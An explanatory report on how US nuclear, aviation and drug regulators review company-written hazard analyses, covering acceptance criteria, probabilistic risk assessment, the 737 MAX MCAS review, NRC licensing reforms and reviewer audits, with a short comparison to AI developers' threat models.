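# Regulator review of industry-submitted hazard analyses in nuclear power, aviation and drugs

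## Who writes the hazard analysis, what it contains and who checks it

In the United States, a federal agency has to approve a reactor before it can run, an airliner before it can carry passengers and a new medicine before it can go on sale. In all three industries, the company seeking approval writes the hazard analysis, which describes how the product could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what prevents it. Government staff then check the company's work but rarely redo it from the beginning. The arrangement is decades old and some of its failures have killed people, so there is a long record of what this kind of checking catches and misses. Governments now face a similar task with AI developers, who write their own accounts of how their models could do damage.

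The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks hazard analyses when it licenses reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it approves medicines. The company asking for approval is called the applicant or, for a drug, the sponsor. Each review starts from the documents the company submits. Agency staff assess them against criteria published in advance, send the company written questions, rerun some of its calculations and sometimes consult outside experts. The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's own employees make findings on the agency's behalf.

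### Why the company writes it

The company writes the hazard analysis because it has the design, the data and the money. A reactor vendor's engineers know why they chose each valve, and a drug sponsor ran the trials and holds the patient records. To write the analysis itself, an agency would have to hire a second engineering department for every product, and would then need somebody else to check the result.

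The law also puts the burden of proof on the company. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared the nuclear, aviation, pharmaceutical and food industries and found that government agencies usually define how much risk is acceptable, while developers have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, the company proposes how it will show compliance (by analysis, ground test, flight test or simulator) and must get the FAA's agreement.

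Under this arrangement, the people who check the analysis know less about the product than the people who wrote it, and the writers gain from approval. This can be a problem even if nobody lies, because the analysis depends on many judgements about which failures to list, how bad each would be and whether two of them could happen together. A team with a delivery date may settle the close judgements in its own favour. Reviewers can dispute a judgement that is written down, but it is much harder for them to notice a failure that the team never thought of or considered too minor to include.

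### One application through each agency

A recent nuclear example is TerraPower's plan to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the company and the staff were in talks long before the filing, and TerraPower submitted reports on single technical topics, 13 of which the staff reviewed alongside the application. TerraPower applied for a construction permit on 28 March 2024, and the staff accepted the application for detailed review on 21 May. They reviewed the company's preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its possible accidents and its protections, and made heavy use of audits, in which reviewers examine the company's underlying records. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, heard from TerraPower and the staff in October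 2025 and wrote in support of the permit on 16 November. The staff finished their safety evaluation report, which gives the agency's findings and reasons, the same month. Nobody petitioned to intervene, and the commissioners authorised the permit after a mandatory hearing, as the NRC (2026) announced on 4 March.

The permit allows TerraPower's subsidiary to build the plant, but the subsidiary needs a separate operating licence to run it. Under NRC rules, a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that, and this applicant did not. The advisory committee listed matters for close attention at the next stage, including sodium fires, the passive cooling design and the response to reactivity accidents (unplanned surges in the chain reaction). The agency had scheduled 27 months for the review and took 18, according to World Nuclear News'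 *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

The NRC's licensing process is changing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that another change will limit the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues. The NRC has also adopted a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

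An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design, or for a change to one it already holds. Early in the process, the company and the FAA agree how the company will show compliance. The company then lists and ranks the possible failures and runs its analyses and tests, and the FAA, or company employees acting for it, decides whether the design meets each rule. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down by moving the tail, went through an extra check. After crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, the FAA set up a board of specialists who had no routine part in certifying the aircraft. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records that they reviewed Boeing's material from May 2019 to October 2020. The board found the new design compliant and safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA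 closed 11 action items, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

Two of those items are mild examples of the information gap. The board noticed that the probabilities in Boeing's MCAS failure diagrams were inconsistent with one another, and learned that Boeing had sent a draft as a courtesy and was still editing it. It also noticed that Boeing's safety assessment did not formally analyze how the wing spoilers, panels that reduce lift, interacted with MCAS and the tail trim. Boeing had data on the aerodynamic effects but had not submitted it as evidence of compliance. Reviewers who only checked off the contents of the submission would have had no reason to know the data existed.

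A drug sponsor can meet FDA staff before filing to agree on which tables of patient data the staff will need. It then submits a new drug application (NDA), and federal regulations specify the contents in detail (eCFR, *Content and format of an NDA*). The application has separate sections for specialists in chemistry and manufacturing, animal toxicology, the drug's behaviour in the human body, clinical trials, and statistics. Reviewers can ask for more data, and the FDA may extend the review if the sponsor takes more than 30 days to answer. Four months after filing, the sponsor must send an update with any new safety information. The FDA may also give the application's summary to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter explaining why it cannot approve the application as submitted.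 A sponsor that resubmits must update the safety information again.

### The reactor submission

According to the NRC's *Safety Review*, the applicant's safety analysis report details all important aspects of the design, and agency staff check the design against the regulations. For conventional reactors, staff use the Standard Review Plan, a public manual of what to review and what to accept. The report's accident analysis takes two forms, which treat probability very differently.

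One form deals with design basis accidents, which the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. The company assumes that an event such as the break of a large coolant pipe happens, and usually that some piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment. Then it calculates whether the remaining systems keep the fuel cool and keep radiation doses outside the plant below the legal limits. Once an event is on the list of design basis accidents, its likelihood hardly matters. Severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged, are not on that list. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation for New Reactors* (2015), a chapter of the Standard Review Plan, notes that equipment meant for severe accidents does not have to meet the same requirements as equipment meant for design basis accidents. The company must still describe and analyse that equipment.

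The other form is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers try to add up the likelihood of every route to serious damage. They start with an initiating event, follow what happens as each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and a backup pump then fails one time in 100. That path leads to damage about once in two million years (0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 per year). A real assessment sums a very large number of such paths to estimate how often the core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape. The total can only include paths that somebody thought of, and the multiplication understates the risk if one cause can disable the generators and the pump together.

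For most existing plants, risk assessment supplemented a list of design basis accidents that engineers had already drawn up by judgement. TerraPower's Kemmerer application is the first power reactor application the NRC has reviewed that uses risk assessment to build the whole safety argument. The estimated frequency of an event helps determine whether it enters the licensing analysis and which equipment has to meet the strictest standards. The company estimated that accidents that would melt a substantial amount of fuel were so rare that it left them out of that analysis, and the NRC staff accepted this for the construction permit.

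The assessment behind that argument was unfinished, as one would expect of a preliminary design. It covered only failures that begin inside the plant's own systems. Earthquakes, internal fires, internal floods and high winds will be assessed for the operating licence. Without an earthquake assessment, the staff made a cruder check, asking how large the dose would be if shaking broke several things at once and nothing limited the release. As a result, TerraPower changed its seismic classification and the treatment of some sodium pipes. The staff also noted limited experience with one of the assessment's main inputs, how often passive components such as vessels and pipes leak. Engineers have good data on how often pumps fail to start, but much less on these leaks, and Kemmerer's safety depends largely on passive components.

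NRC reviewers may never receive the full risk assessment. Until 2007, companies seeking certification of a standard reactor design had to submit it separately. Since then, they have had to include only a description of the assessment and its results in the safety analysis report. The complete version, with its models, data and computer codes, stays at the applicant's offices, where NRC staff can inspect it. The NRC expects the description to be enough for most reviews and tells staff to use audits and formal written questions (requests for additional information) where they need clarification. This is a reasonable way to avoid overloading reviewers with computer files, but they see how the model works only where they decide to look. That limitation is more serious when the model helps determine which accidents count.

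### The aircraft submission

An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each of the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. They start the assessment before the detailed design exists and update it as the design develops. For each failure, they judge the effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board, and assign a severity class based on the worst credible effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be, which the FAA expresses as an average probability per flight hour.

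| Severity class | Typical effect | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew overloaded, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million or rarer |
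| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or rarer |

These are orders of magnitude. For the hazardous and catastrophic classes, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the target.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave a ceiling of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. Analysing every fault to prove that the total stayed under the ceiling was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the number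 because the aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns applicants that a calculation meeting the number proves little if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Assigning a severity class is a matter of judgement, which the FAA describes as "necessarily qualitative". Among other things, the class determines how much analysis the company has to do. An appraisal of the design and its installation can be enough for a minor failure, while a catastrophic one calls for a very thorough assessment, usually with numbers. The class can also depend on an assumption about pilots, because prompt action by the crew can make a dangerous failure manageable. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If the crew can recognise the failure and the response would not overload them, the analysis may assume that they carry it out successfully.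 In its current guidance, the FAA asks companies to verify those conditions with pilots and human factors specialists, and to consider what happens if the crew reacts late or does nothing. The severity class that Boeing gave to the original MCAS became a central issue after the crashes.

Once a failure has a class, engineers use a fault tree to see whether the design meets the target. They write the failure they want to avoid at the top and its possible causes beneath it. They add the probabilities of events when any one of them would be enough to cause the failure (a good approximation when the probabilities are small), and multiply them when the events must happen together. They continue downwards until they reach parts whose failure rates they know from testing or service. Many companies also work from the bottom up with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider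 what would happen if each part failed.

A single sensor that fails once in 100,000 flight hours, with no backup, meets its target if a false reading would have a major effect, so the company can leave the design unchanged. If the effect would be catastrophic, the same sensor misses the target by a factor of 10,000, and the company must add at least a second sensor and some means of comparing the two.

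If two sensors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. That is a tenth of the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, a power fault or the same software mistake in each, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million per hour. That is a thousand times higher than the first figure and a hundred times over the limit. To get back under the limit, the company would have to show that shared causes account for no more than one failure in 10,000, which is very hard to measure.

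With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure, however rare, to lead to catastrophe. It also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the company can show that they are independent. A reviewer testing a fault tree should therefore examine where the company multiplied probabilities, since each multiplication relies on the claim that the failures are independent.

If one of two sensors can fail without anybody noticing, the aircraft may fly for weeks with only one working. In an FAA example, when the remaining component fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than 1 in 10,000. A sensor with the same failure rate would need a check about every ten flight hours to meet that limit. The FAA tells applicants to prefer a monitor that reports the failure at once, where practical.

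### The drug submission

The FDA receives far more of the underlying evidence. The application must include reports of every study of the drug that the sponsor paid for, and any other relevant information the sponsor obtained from any source, such as foreign sales experience and unpublished papers. It must also cover trials that the sponsor stopped early or never fully analysed, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable result. The eCFR text also requires tables of data on each patient in the main trials, and an integrated summary that pools the safety evidence from all sources and breaks it down by gender, age and race. This pooled record of what happened to the people who took the drug is called the safety database. FDA laboratories can also test the product, and sponsors must supply enough for them to run each test three times.

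To counter the sponsor's interest in the outcome, the FDA requires it to submit the individual case form for every patient who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, including patients on placebo, whether or not anyone believes the drug was responsible. The sponsor can give its opinion on causes, but the FDA sees the cases and can form its own. The gap between what the company knows and what the reviewer sees is therefore much smaller than in reactor review, where the reviewer has a description of the model and a right to visit. The remaining gap comes mostly from the sponsor's decisions about which patients to enroll, how long to follow them and which events to count. Those decisions were at issue with Vioxx, a painkiller whose trials raised questions about heart attacks.

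Even with a complete safety database, a reviewer cannot rule out rare harms. If 3,000 patients took the drug and none suffered liver failure, the true rate could still be above zero. If each patient's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is called the rule of three. For 3,000 patients, it leaves open any rate up to about 1 in 1,000, so if two million people later took the drug, as many as 2,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients with no cases.

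The rule applies only when no patient had the event. For events such as heart attacks, which also happen to many people who take no drug, reviewers have to compare patients on the drug with patients on something else. A modest increase in a common illness can harm more people than a rare and striking reaction, and it is easier to miss because no single case looks unusual.

The same arithmetic shows why the aviation submission looks so different. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without the failure to demonstrate, by experience alone, a rate below one in a billion per flight hour. The previous generation of the 737 had flown more than 190 million hours when the FAA's board reported, and a perfect record over that time would exclude only rates above roughly 1 in 63 million. No test programme comes near three billion hours, so the company has to measure the failure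 rates of parts and use them to calculate the rate for the whole system, and the reviewer has to judge that calculation. A drug sponsor, by contrast, has no fault tree for the human body with reliable numbers, so it must depend on counting what happened to patients.

### The AI counterpart

AI developers write threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, and which capabilities each step needs. One might describe a person with some biology training who wants to make a dangerous virus, list the stages of the work, and identify where an AI model would supply help that the person lacks. Like a hazard analysis, a threat model traces a path from a cause to a harm and identifies what stands in the way. But an attacker, unlike a failing sensor, looks for the weakest point in a design. The FAA expressly excludes sabotage from the external events that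 its guidance covers. Developers also lack anything like a sensor's known failure rate for the steps in a threat model. Özcan found that AI risk management relied mainly on companies governing themselves, with only loosely defined conditions for when they should act.

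## How the NRC sets acceptance criteria before it reads an application

The NRC published its conditions for approving a conventional reactor half a century ago, so a company can read them before deciding what to build. These conditions are called acceptance criteria, and if an applicant meets one, the reviewer will treat the matching legal requirement as satisfied. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* arranges the criteria in 19 chapters, from site characteristics to severe accidents.

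### Where the criteria came from

The NRC issued the first Standard Review Plan in 1975 to make reviews consistent, after its staff had spent years settling similar design questions for one plant after another. An internal letter of August 1975, quoted in the introduction to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), described the plan as the result of "hundreds of conscious choices made by the staff and by the nuclear industry". The plan's specific criteria are closer to precedent than to a theory of how safe a reactor should be. In a draft revision, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996), the agency explained that they typically record solutions its staff had accepted in the past.

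The NRC reissued its Standard Review Plan in 1981 as NUREG-0800, the name it still has. The new version listed the legal requirements for each topic, described how a reviewer should decide whether a plant meets them, and added positions that the NRC had adopted after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC never finalized a 1996 draft revision, although staff used parts of it. It updated the whole plan in 2007, when it expected a new generation of applications. Later revisions to individual sections added subjects such as cyber security and aircraft impacts.

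The NRC's Standard Review Plan describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulations, and only the regulations bind applicants. But a 1982 rule requires anyone applying to build or run a light-water reactor (the conventional type, cooled by ordinary water) to compare the plant with the version of the plan in force six months before the NRC formally accepts the application for review. The applicant must identify every difference in design features, analytical techniques and procedures, and explain how each alternative satisfies the regulations.

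The NRC also warned in 1996 that applicants who depart from the criteria "must expect longer review times and more extensive questioning". It reasoned that its staff had put great effort into developing the criteria and might need as much again to assess something different. For a company with investors waiting, the prospect of delay can make a voluntary criterion work much like a rule.

The assigned reviewer and a manager also have some freedom to decide, before a review starts, how deep it will go. They can pass quickly over a design identical to one the agency has already approved, or spend longer on a feature that has caused trouble at operating plants. The small-reactor version of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2014) requires reviewers to record those choices in the safety evaluation report. An outsider therefore needs the report as well as the plan to see what staff emphasised, because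 the plan lists only what they might check.

### Section 10.4.4 in working order

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 10.4.4 Turbine Bypass System* (2007) is a convenient example because it is eight pages long and covers a fairly minor piece of equipment. When demand for electricity drops suddenly, the turbine needs less steam than the reactor is producing. The bypass system sends the surplus straight to the condensers so that the reactor can keep running. If the bypass fails, relief valves open, and safety valves may open too. The plant does not need the bypass to shut down safely.

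The section begins with the areas of review. The reviewer examines the system from the branch off the main steam line to the condensers, and asks whether a failure there could harm essential equipment, whether operators can isolate a leaking part and test the system, and whether an instrument fault could trigger the system accidentally. The section refers the reviewer to other parts of the plan for related subjects, such as fire protection and earthquake classification.

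The acceptance criteria come next, each tied to a named regulation. Two of them rest on the General Design Criteria, the NRC's minimum design requirements for reactors. Under Criterion 4, the applicant must show that a pipe break or malfunction in the bypass would not adversely affect the systems needed for safe shutdown or for dealing with accidents. Under Criterion 34, which concerns the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown, the applicant must show that operators can use the bypass in a normal shutdown. Neither includes a number or a test, so the reviewer has to judge whether the applicant has shown enough.

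Another, much more specific criterion covers boiling water reactors that have no separate system to control leakage from the main steam isolation valves. The accident analysis for these reactors assumes that the bypass lines will trap radioactive material. The applicant can avoid building those lines to the highest seismic class by analysing how they would respond to the earthquake after which the plant must still be able to shut down, applying the NRC's quality assurance rules, and providing reliable power so that an operator could open the leakage path even if one active component had failed.

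The NRC then gives a technical rationale for applying these requirements to a system that it does not class as important to safety. A break in the bypass could damage something nearby that is important to safety, and using the bypass in ordinary shutdowns reduces the demands on safety systems. An applicant with an unusual design can use this rationale to see what its alternative would have to achieve.

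In the review procedures, the reviewer checks that the safety analysis report (SAR) includes the piping diagrams and the system's capacity, including the largest drop in electrical load that the plant can absorb. The reviewer then uses engineering judgement and failure modes and effects analyses to determine whether a bypass that fails to operate would prevent any essential system from working, and whether a burst high-energy pipe would damage nearby safety equipment. For the first question, the NRC states, "Statements in the SAR that confirm the above are acceptable," but it gives no such permission for the second.

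Accepting the applicant's statement is defensible for this system because the relief and safety valves handle emergencies. But it means part of the government's finding can rest on a sentence the applicant wrote. This would be dangerous for a system whose failure the applicant had misunderstood, because the statement would repeat the mistake.

The section ends with model wording for the safety evaluation report, stating that the applicant has met each criterion and that the design "is therefore acceptable". The reviewer must verify that the information and any calculations support those conclusions, and must also give the basis for them. Standard wording makes findings on different plants easy to compare and reminds the reviewer what needs support. However, the NRC supplies no matching text for a refusal, so a reviewer with doubts has to write their own.

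### Five limits for a loss of coolant

The NRC has written some acceptance criteria into its regulations, which makes them binding. A well-known set is in 10 CFR 50.46, which governs the emergency system that cools the reactor if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its water. The applicant calculates what would happen to the fuel and its cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel pellets.

| Calculated result | Limit |
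|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2200°F (1204°C) |
| Oxidation at the worst point on the cladding | 17% of the original thickness |
| Hydrogen from cladding reacting with water or steam | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Still possible to cool |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low and heat removal continues for as long as the fuel needs it |

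The cladding is a zirconium alloy that oxidises in very hot steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's 2026 proposal to rewrite its licensing rules, recounts how its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, arrived at the temperature and oxidation limits in 1973. The commission wanted the cladding to stay intact enough to hold the pellets in separate rods, with room for water to flow between them. It feared that swollen cladding would block the water, or that pellets would fall into a heap that would be hard to cool. It thought these limits made the requirement for a coolable core unnecessary, but kept that requirement to state the basic objective.

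To show that it meets the limits, the applicant simulates pipe breaks of different sizes in different places and looks for the worst. If it uses a realistic model, it must also allow for uncertainty. It can instead use a set of deliberately pessimistic modelling rules in an appendix to the regulations. Suppose a realistic model gives a best estimate of 1,900°F for the worst break, and uncertainty in the model and its inputs puts the upper estimate at 2,120°F. The reviewer compares the upper estimate with the limit and finds that it is 80°F lower, so it passes. Oxidation of 7% and hydrogen of 0.4% would also pass. An upper estimate of 2,230°F would fail, even with the same best estimate, and the applicant would have to lower the reactor's power, improve the cooling or justify a less uncertain model.

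The comparison takes a moment. Most of the reviewer's work goes into deciding whether to believe the 2,120.

Cladding that stays within both the 2200°F and 17% limits may still turn brittle in an accident. Cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in service, and research that the NRC began in 1997 showed that this hydrogen speeds up embrittlement. Reactor operators now leave fuel in the core for longer than they did in the early 1970s, which gives the cladding more time to absorb hydrogen. The agency's researchers recommended new criteria in 2008. Its staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in 2016, and the commissioners returned it for more work in April 2024.

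Experiments also revealed a hazard that the 1973 limits do not address. In a 2006 test at Norway's Halden reactor, a segment of a very heavily used fuel rod burst, and a large amount of the fuel above the opening escaped. More than 40% of the specimen's fuel was nearly powder. The test fuel had produced far more energy per tonne than the NRC allows in American plants, and the agency's researchers judged in 2008 that the existing limit on fuel use was probably low enough to prevent significant losses. In 2015, NRC staff saw no imminent safety concern. Even so, an applicant could have met every limit in the table without telling a reviewer anything about this kind of failure.

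The 2026 proposal would leave the 2200°F limit in section 50.46 unchanged and add a voluntary alternative, section 50.46a, for companies willing to address the embrittlement findings. Under the alternative, 2200°F would appear in guidance as one acceptable limit instead of in the regulation. Plants that stay under section 50.46 would keep its current criteria. The NRC would continue to assess their safety each year and consider later whether they need new requirements.

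The analysis must now cover breaks up to a complete severing of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The alternative, 50.46a, would also count breaks above a certain size as beyond the design basis, because they are much less likely than smaller ones. The NRC expects this to eliminate or greatly reduce the amount of escaping fuel that companies calculate. The change may well be right, given how unlikely such breaks are, but the reduction would come from new calculation rules, not from tougher fuel.

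### What fixed criteria catch and miss

Companies can design to published criteria, two reviewers using them should reach similar answers about the same plant, and the agency can compare results from different applicants. The criteria also reduce the information gap between company and agency. A reviewer who receives a list of departures from the criteria knows where the unfamiliar engineering is, and the applicant has already had to defend it in writing. Without the criteria, the reviewer would have to read the whole design to find it.

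That list covers only departures from the plan, so it leaves out any hazard that neither the plan nor the application mentions, as with the powdered fuel. Criteria based on past solutions are good at catching a design that falls short of earlier plants, but much weaker at catching a danger that earlier plants did not have.

New reactor types make this worse. The NRC wrote the Standard Review Plan for large light-water reactors. TerraPower's sodium-cooled core at Kemmerer has no steam to oxidise its cladding, so the oxidation limit in section 50.46 would be irrelevant there. Even for small light-water reactors, the NRC acknowledged in 2014 that some of its General Design Criteria might be insufficient and others unnecessary. Its solution was to write a separate review standard for each design if the company engaged with the agency early enough. A table in each standard shows which sections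 of the Standard Review Plan staff can use unchanged, which need small changes, which need replacing and which do not apply. This keeps the advantages of published criteria, but the agency has to develop them while talking to the one company they will apply to, so they are less independent of the applicant than criteria written years before.

Detailed requirements can also create paperwork that has almost no bearing on safety. When the NRC certified the AP1000 reactor design, it specified that some information could not be changed without its approval. The builders of two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia found that this information included an entire document, so even editing its bibliography required a licence amendment. The NRC now cites this as a waste of effort on both sides.

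### Britain asks for an argument

Britain relies less on prescribed solutions. Its Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and a nuclear operator has to show how it has done so. The operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation then assess it.

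British inspectors also have a public manual, the Safety Assessment Principles, and like the NRC's it does not bind operators. Under its numerical targets, the risk of death from accidents for a member of the public off the site should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in a million.

Under section 50.46, the operator of the reactor with an upper estimate of 2,120°F has nothing more to show about temperature, because the estimate is below the 2,200°F limit. A British operator would have to explain why 2,200°F was the right limit for its fuel and why it had not, for example, fitted another pump to lower the temperature further. It could decline the pump only by showing that the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This duty continues after a plant meets its target, although inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements once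 it reaches the objective.

This suits novel designs, since an operator can argue from the physics of its own reactor without first asking for an exemption from rules written for another kind. It also makes the company responsible for the reasoning as well as the result. But decisions are harder to predict and compare, and the system needs inspectors good enough to contest an argument on its merits, whereas even a weak inspector with an American checklist will ask about the items on it.

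Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Britain's armed forces had adopted safety cases for their aircraft, including the Nimrod. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the fire hazard that the inquiry blamed for the crash.

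### The 2026 changes

The July 2026 proposal would move American practice some way towards the British approach. Two new sections of the regulations, 50.220 and 52.220, would let a company propose its own acceptance criteria in place of existing prescriptive ones, including numerical limits, without needing an exemption. The NRC argues that many of its limits reflect what engineers knew when it wrote them. It considered revising the limits one by one, but decided that this would take too many resources and might disturb the legal basis of plants already running. The agency would record the alternatives it approved, with references to its reasons, so that later applicants could reuse them. The record could grow into a second body of precedent like the one behind the 1975 plan.

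An applicant could also depart from a General Design Criterion by justifying the departure in its application. The NRC says it would review the justification as it does now but would no longer require a separate exemption request. For accidents in which the chain reaction surges, applicants currently have to analyse a control rod being thrown out of the core or dropping from it. Under the proposal, they could nominate a different accident that fits their design. That is sensible for a reactor in which neither event is the main danger, but it also gives the applicant more say over what its design is tested against. The reviewer would therefore have to examine the choice of accident as closely as the calculation.

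The NRC proposes to loosen one numerical criterion for everyone. Designers must now show that control room operators would receive no more than 5 rem of radiation in an accident. The limit would rise to 10 rem, or up to 25 where a plant's own risk profile supports it. The agency estimates that each rem adds 4 in 10,000 to a worker's chance of dying of cancer, so the added risk at the limit would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, or to 1% at 25 rem, on top of a normal risk of about 20%. The agency notes that the criterion is for designing the room and that its limits on workers' actual exposure would not change. It also says that a needlessly low limit can lead to extra maintenance, which exposes workers to real radiation to reduce a hypothetical dose. A higher limit would also make it easier to license more highly enriched fuel.

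The package follows a 2025 executive order, and the NRC estimates that it would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion. In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) identified the removal of exemptions as a recurring theme. In a public comment for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, McGuire urged the agency to keep the guardrails needed to protect health and the environment, and to check that its overlapping proposals do not contradict one another. Another of these proposals, described in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), would take a more graded, risk-informed approach to earthquake design.

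None of this was final by late October. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described the rule on reactors already authorised by the Energy or War Department as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final version of the July package was expected in December.

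The NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information* (2026) is guidance for the agency's own reviewers. It supplements the Standard Review Plan when a company uses risk assessment to support an application to build a light-water reactor. The law does not require a probabilistic risk assessment at that stage, and the NRC's main guide to the contents of a preliminary safety analysis report dates from 1978. Under the 2026 guidance, staff check that the company has stated what it uses the assessment for, has a systematic way of finding hazards and handling uncertainty, and has identified the assessment's limitations and planned how to deal with them. The assessment should be about as complete as the design it describes.

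These criteria apply to the quality of the analysis more than to its result, so a company cannot pass simply by reporting a low enough probability. Under the guidance, staff must also weigh risk results together with traditional engineering analysis rather than base their findings on risk results alone, which gives a reviewer grounds to object to a design even when the calculated risk is very small.

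## How reviewers question and recheck a submission, and what deadlines do to it

To decide whether to believe a hazard analysis, a regulator's reviewers can check that the submission is complete, ask written questions, read the files behind it, run their own calculations or reanalyse the raw data. More thorough reviews take longer, and the company has to wait. In the nuclear industry, it also pays for the review by the hour.

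### From checking the contents to redoing the analysis

The NRC does not begin a technical review until it has accepted the application. The NRC instruction *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014) gave staff 60 days to decide whether an application contained everything the regulations require, in enough depth for them to finish the review on a predictable schedule. Previously, an application had needed only enough information for staff to begin the review. The FDA also has 60 days to decide whether to file a drug application, and it can refuse one that is too incomplete to review.

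This check catches missing chapters more reliably than unfinished engineering. In March 2017 the NRC accepted an application from NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, 11 weeks after receiving it. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the company had not finished designing the piping and had no test results for part of a new emergency cooling valve. The NRC also accepted an application from Oklo, another reactor company, but later denied it because information was still missing.

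During a review, NRC staff can send a request for additional information that cites the relevant regulation, explains their doubt and describes the evidence they want. The applicant answers on the docket, the agency's official record. The answer commits the company, so staff can rely on it, and outsiders can read everything in it except trade secrets. This process is slow. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer each request within 30 days, but the company asked for 60 and then met that goal for about 70% of the questions on its main application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest problems.

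An audit is quicker than written questions. Reviewers read the company's calculations and test reports, often in an electronic reading room, and talk to the engineers who wrote them. They can then ask the company to put on the docket only what the safety finding needs. The NRC concluded that its staff had sent NuScale some written questions when it would have been better to start with an audit. When the company returned with a new design, the staff audited first to minimise or eliminate written questions, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. The public sees less of an audit than of a formal exchange of letters.

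NRC engineers can also rerun the applicant's computer model with different inputs, or use a model of their own. A rerun shows which assumptions the result depends on, but it repeats any mistake in the model's physics. A separate model may expose that mistake, but neither method helps with an accident that nobody thinks to simulate.

Drug reviewers can go further because they receive data on each patient. FDA statisticians use these data to try to reproduce the sponsor's main result. They then vary the choices behind it, such as which patients to include, how to account for people who dropped out and when to stop counting side effects.

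In an invented example, a trial gives 2,000 patients a new drug and 2,000 a placebo. The sponsor counts heart attacks until 14 days after each patient's last dose and reports 12 on the drug and 10 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. An FDA statistician counts every heart attack until the end of the trial and finds 26 on the drug and 13 on the placebo, which is twice the risk and much harder to attribute to chance. Both counts are accurate, but a reviewer who had only the sponsor's summary would not have seen the second.

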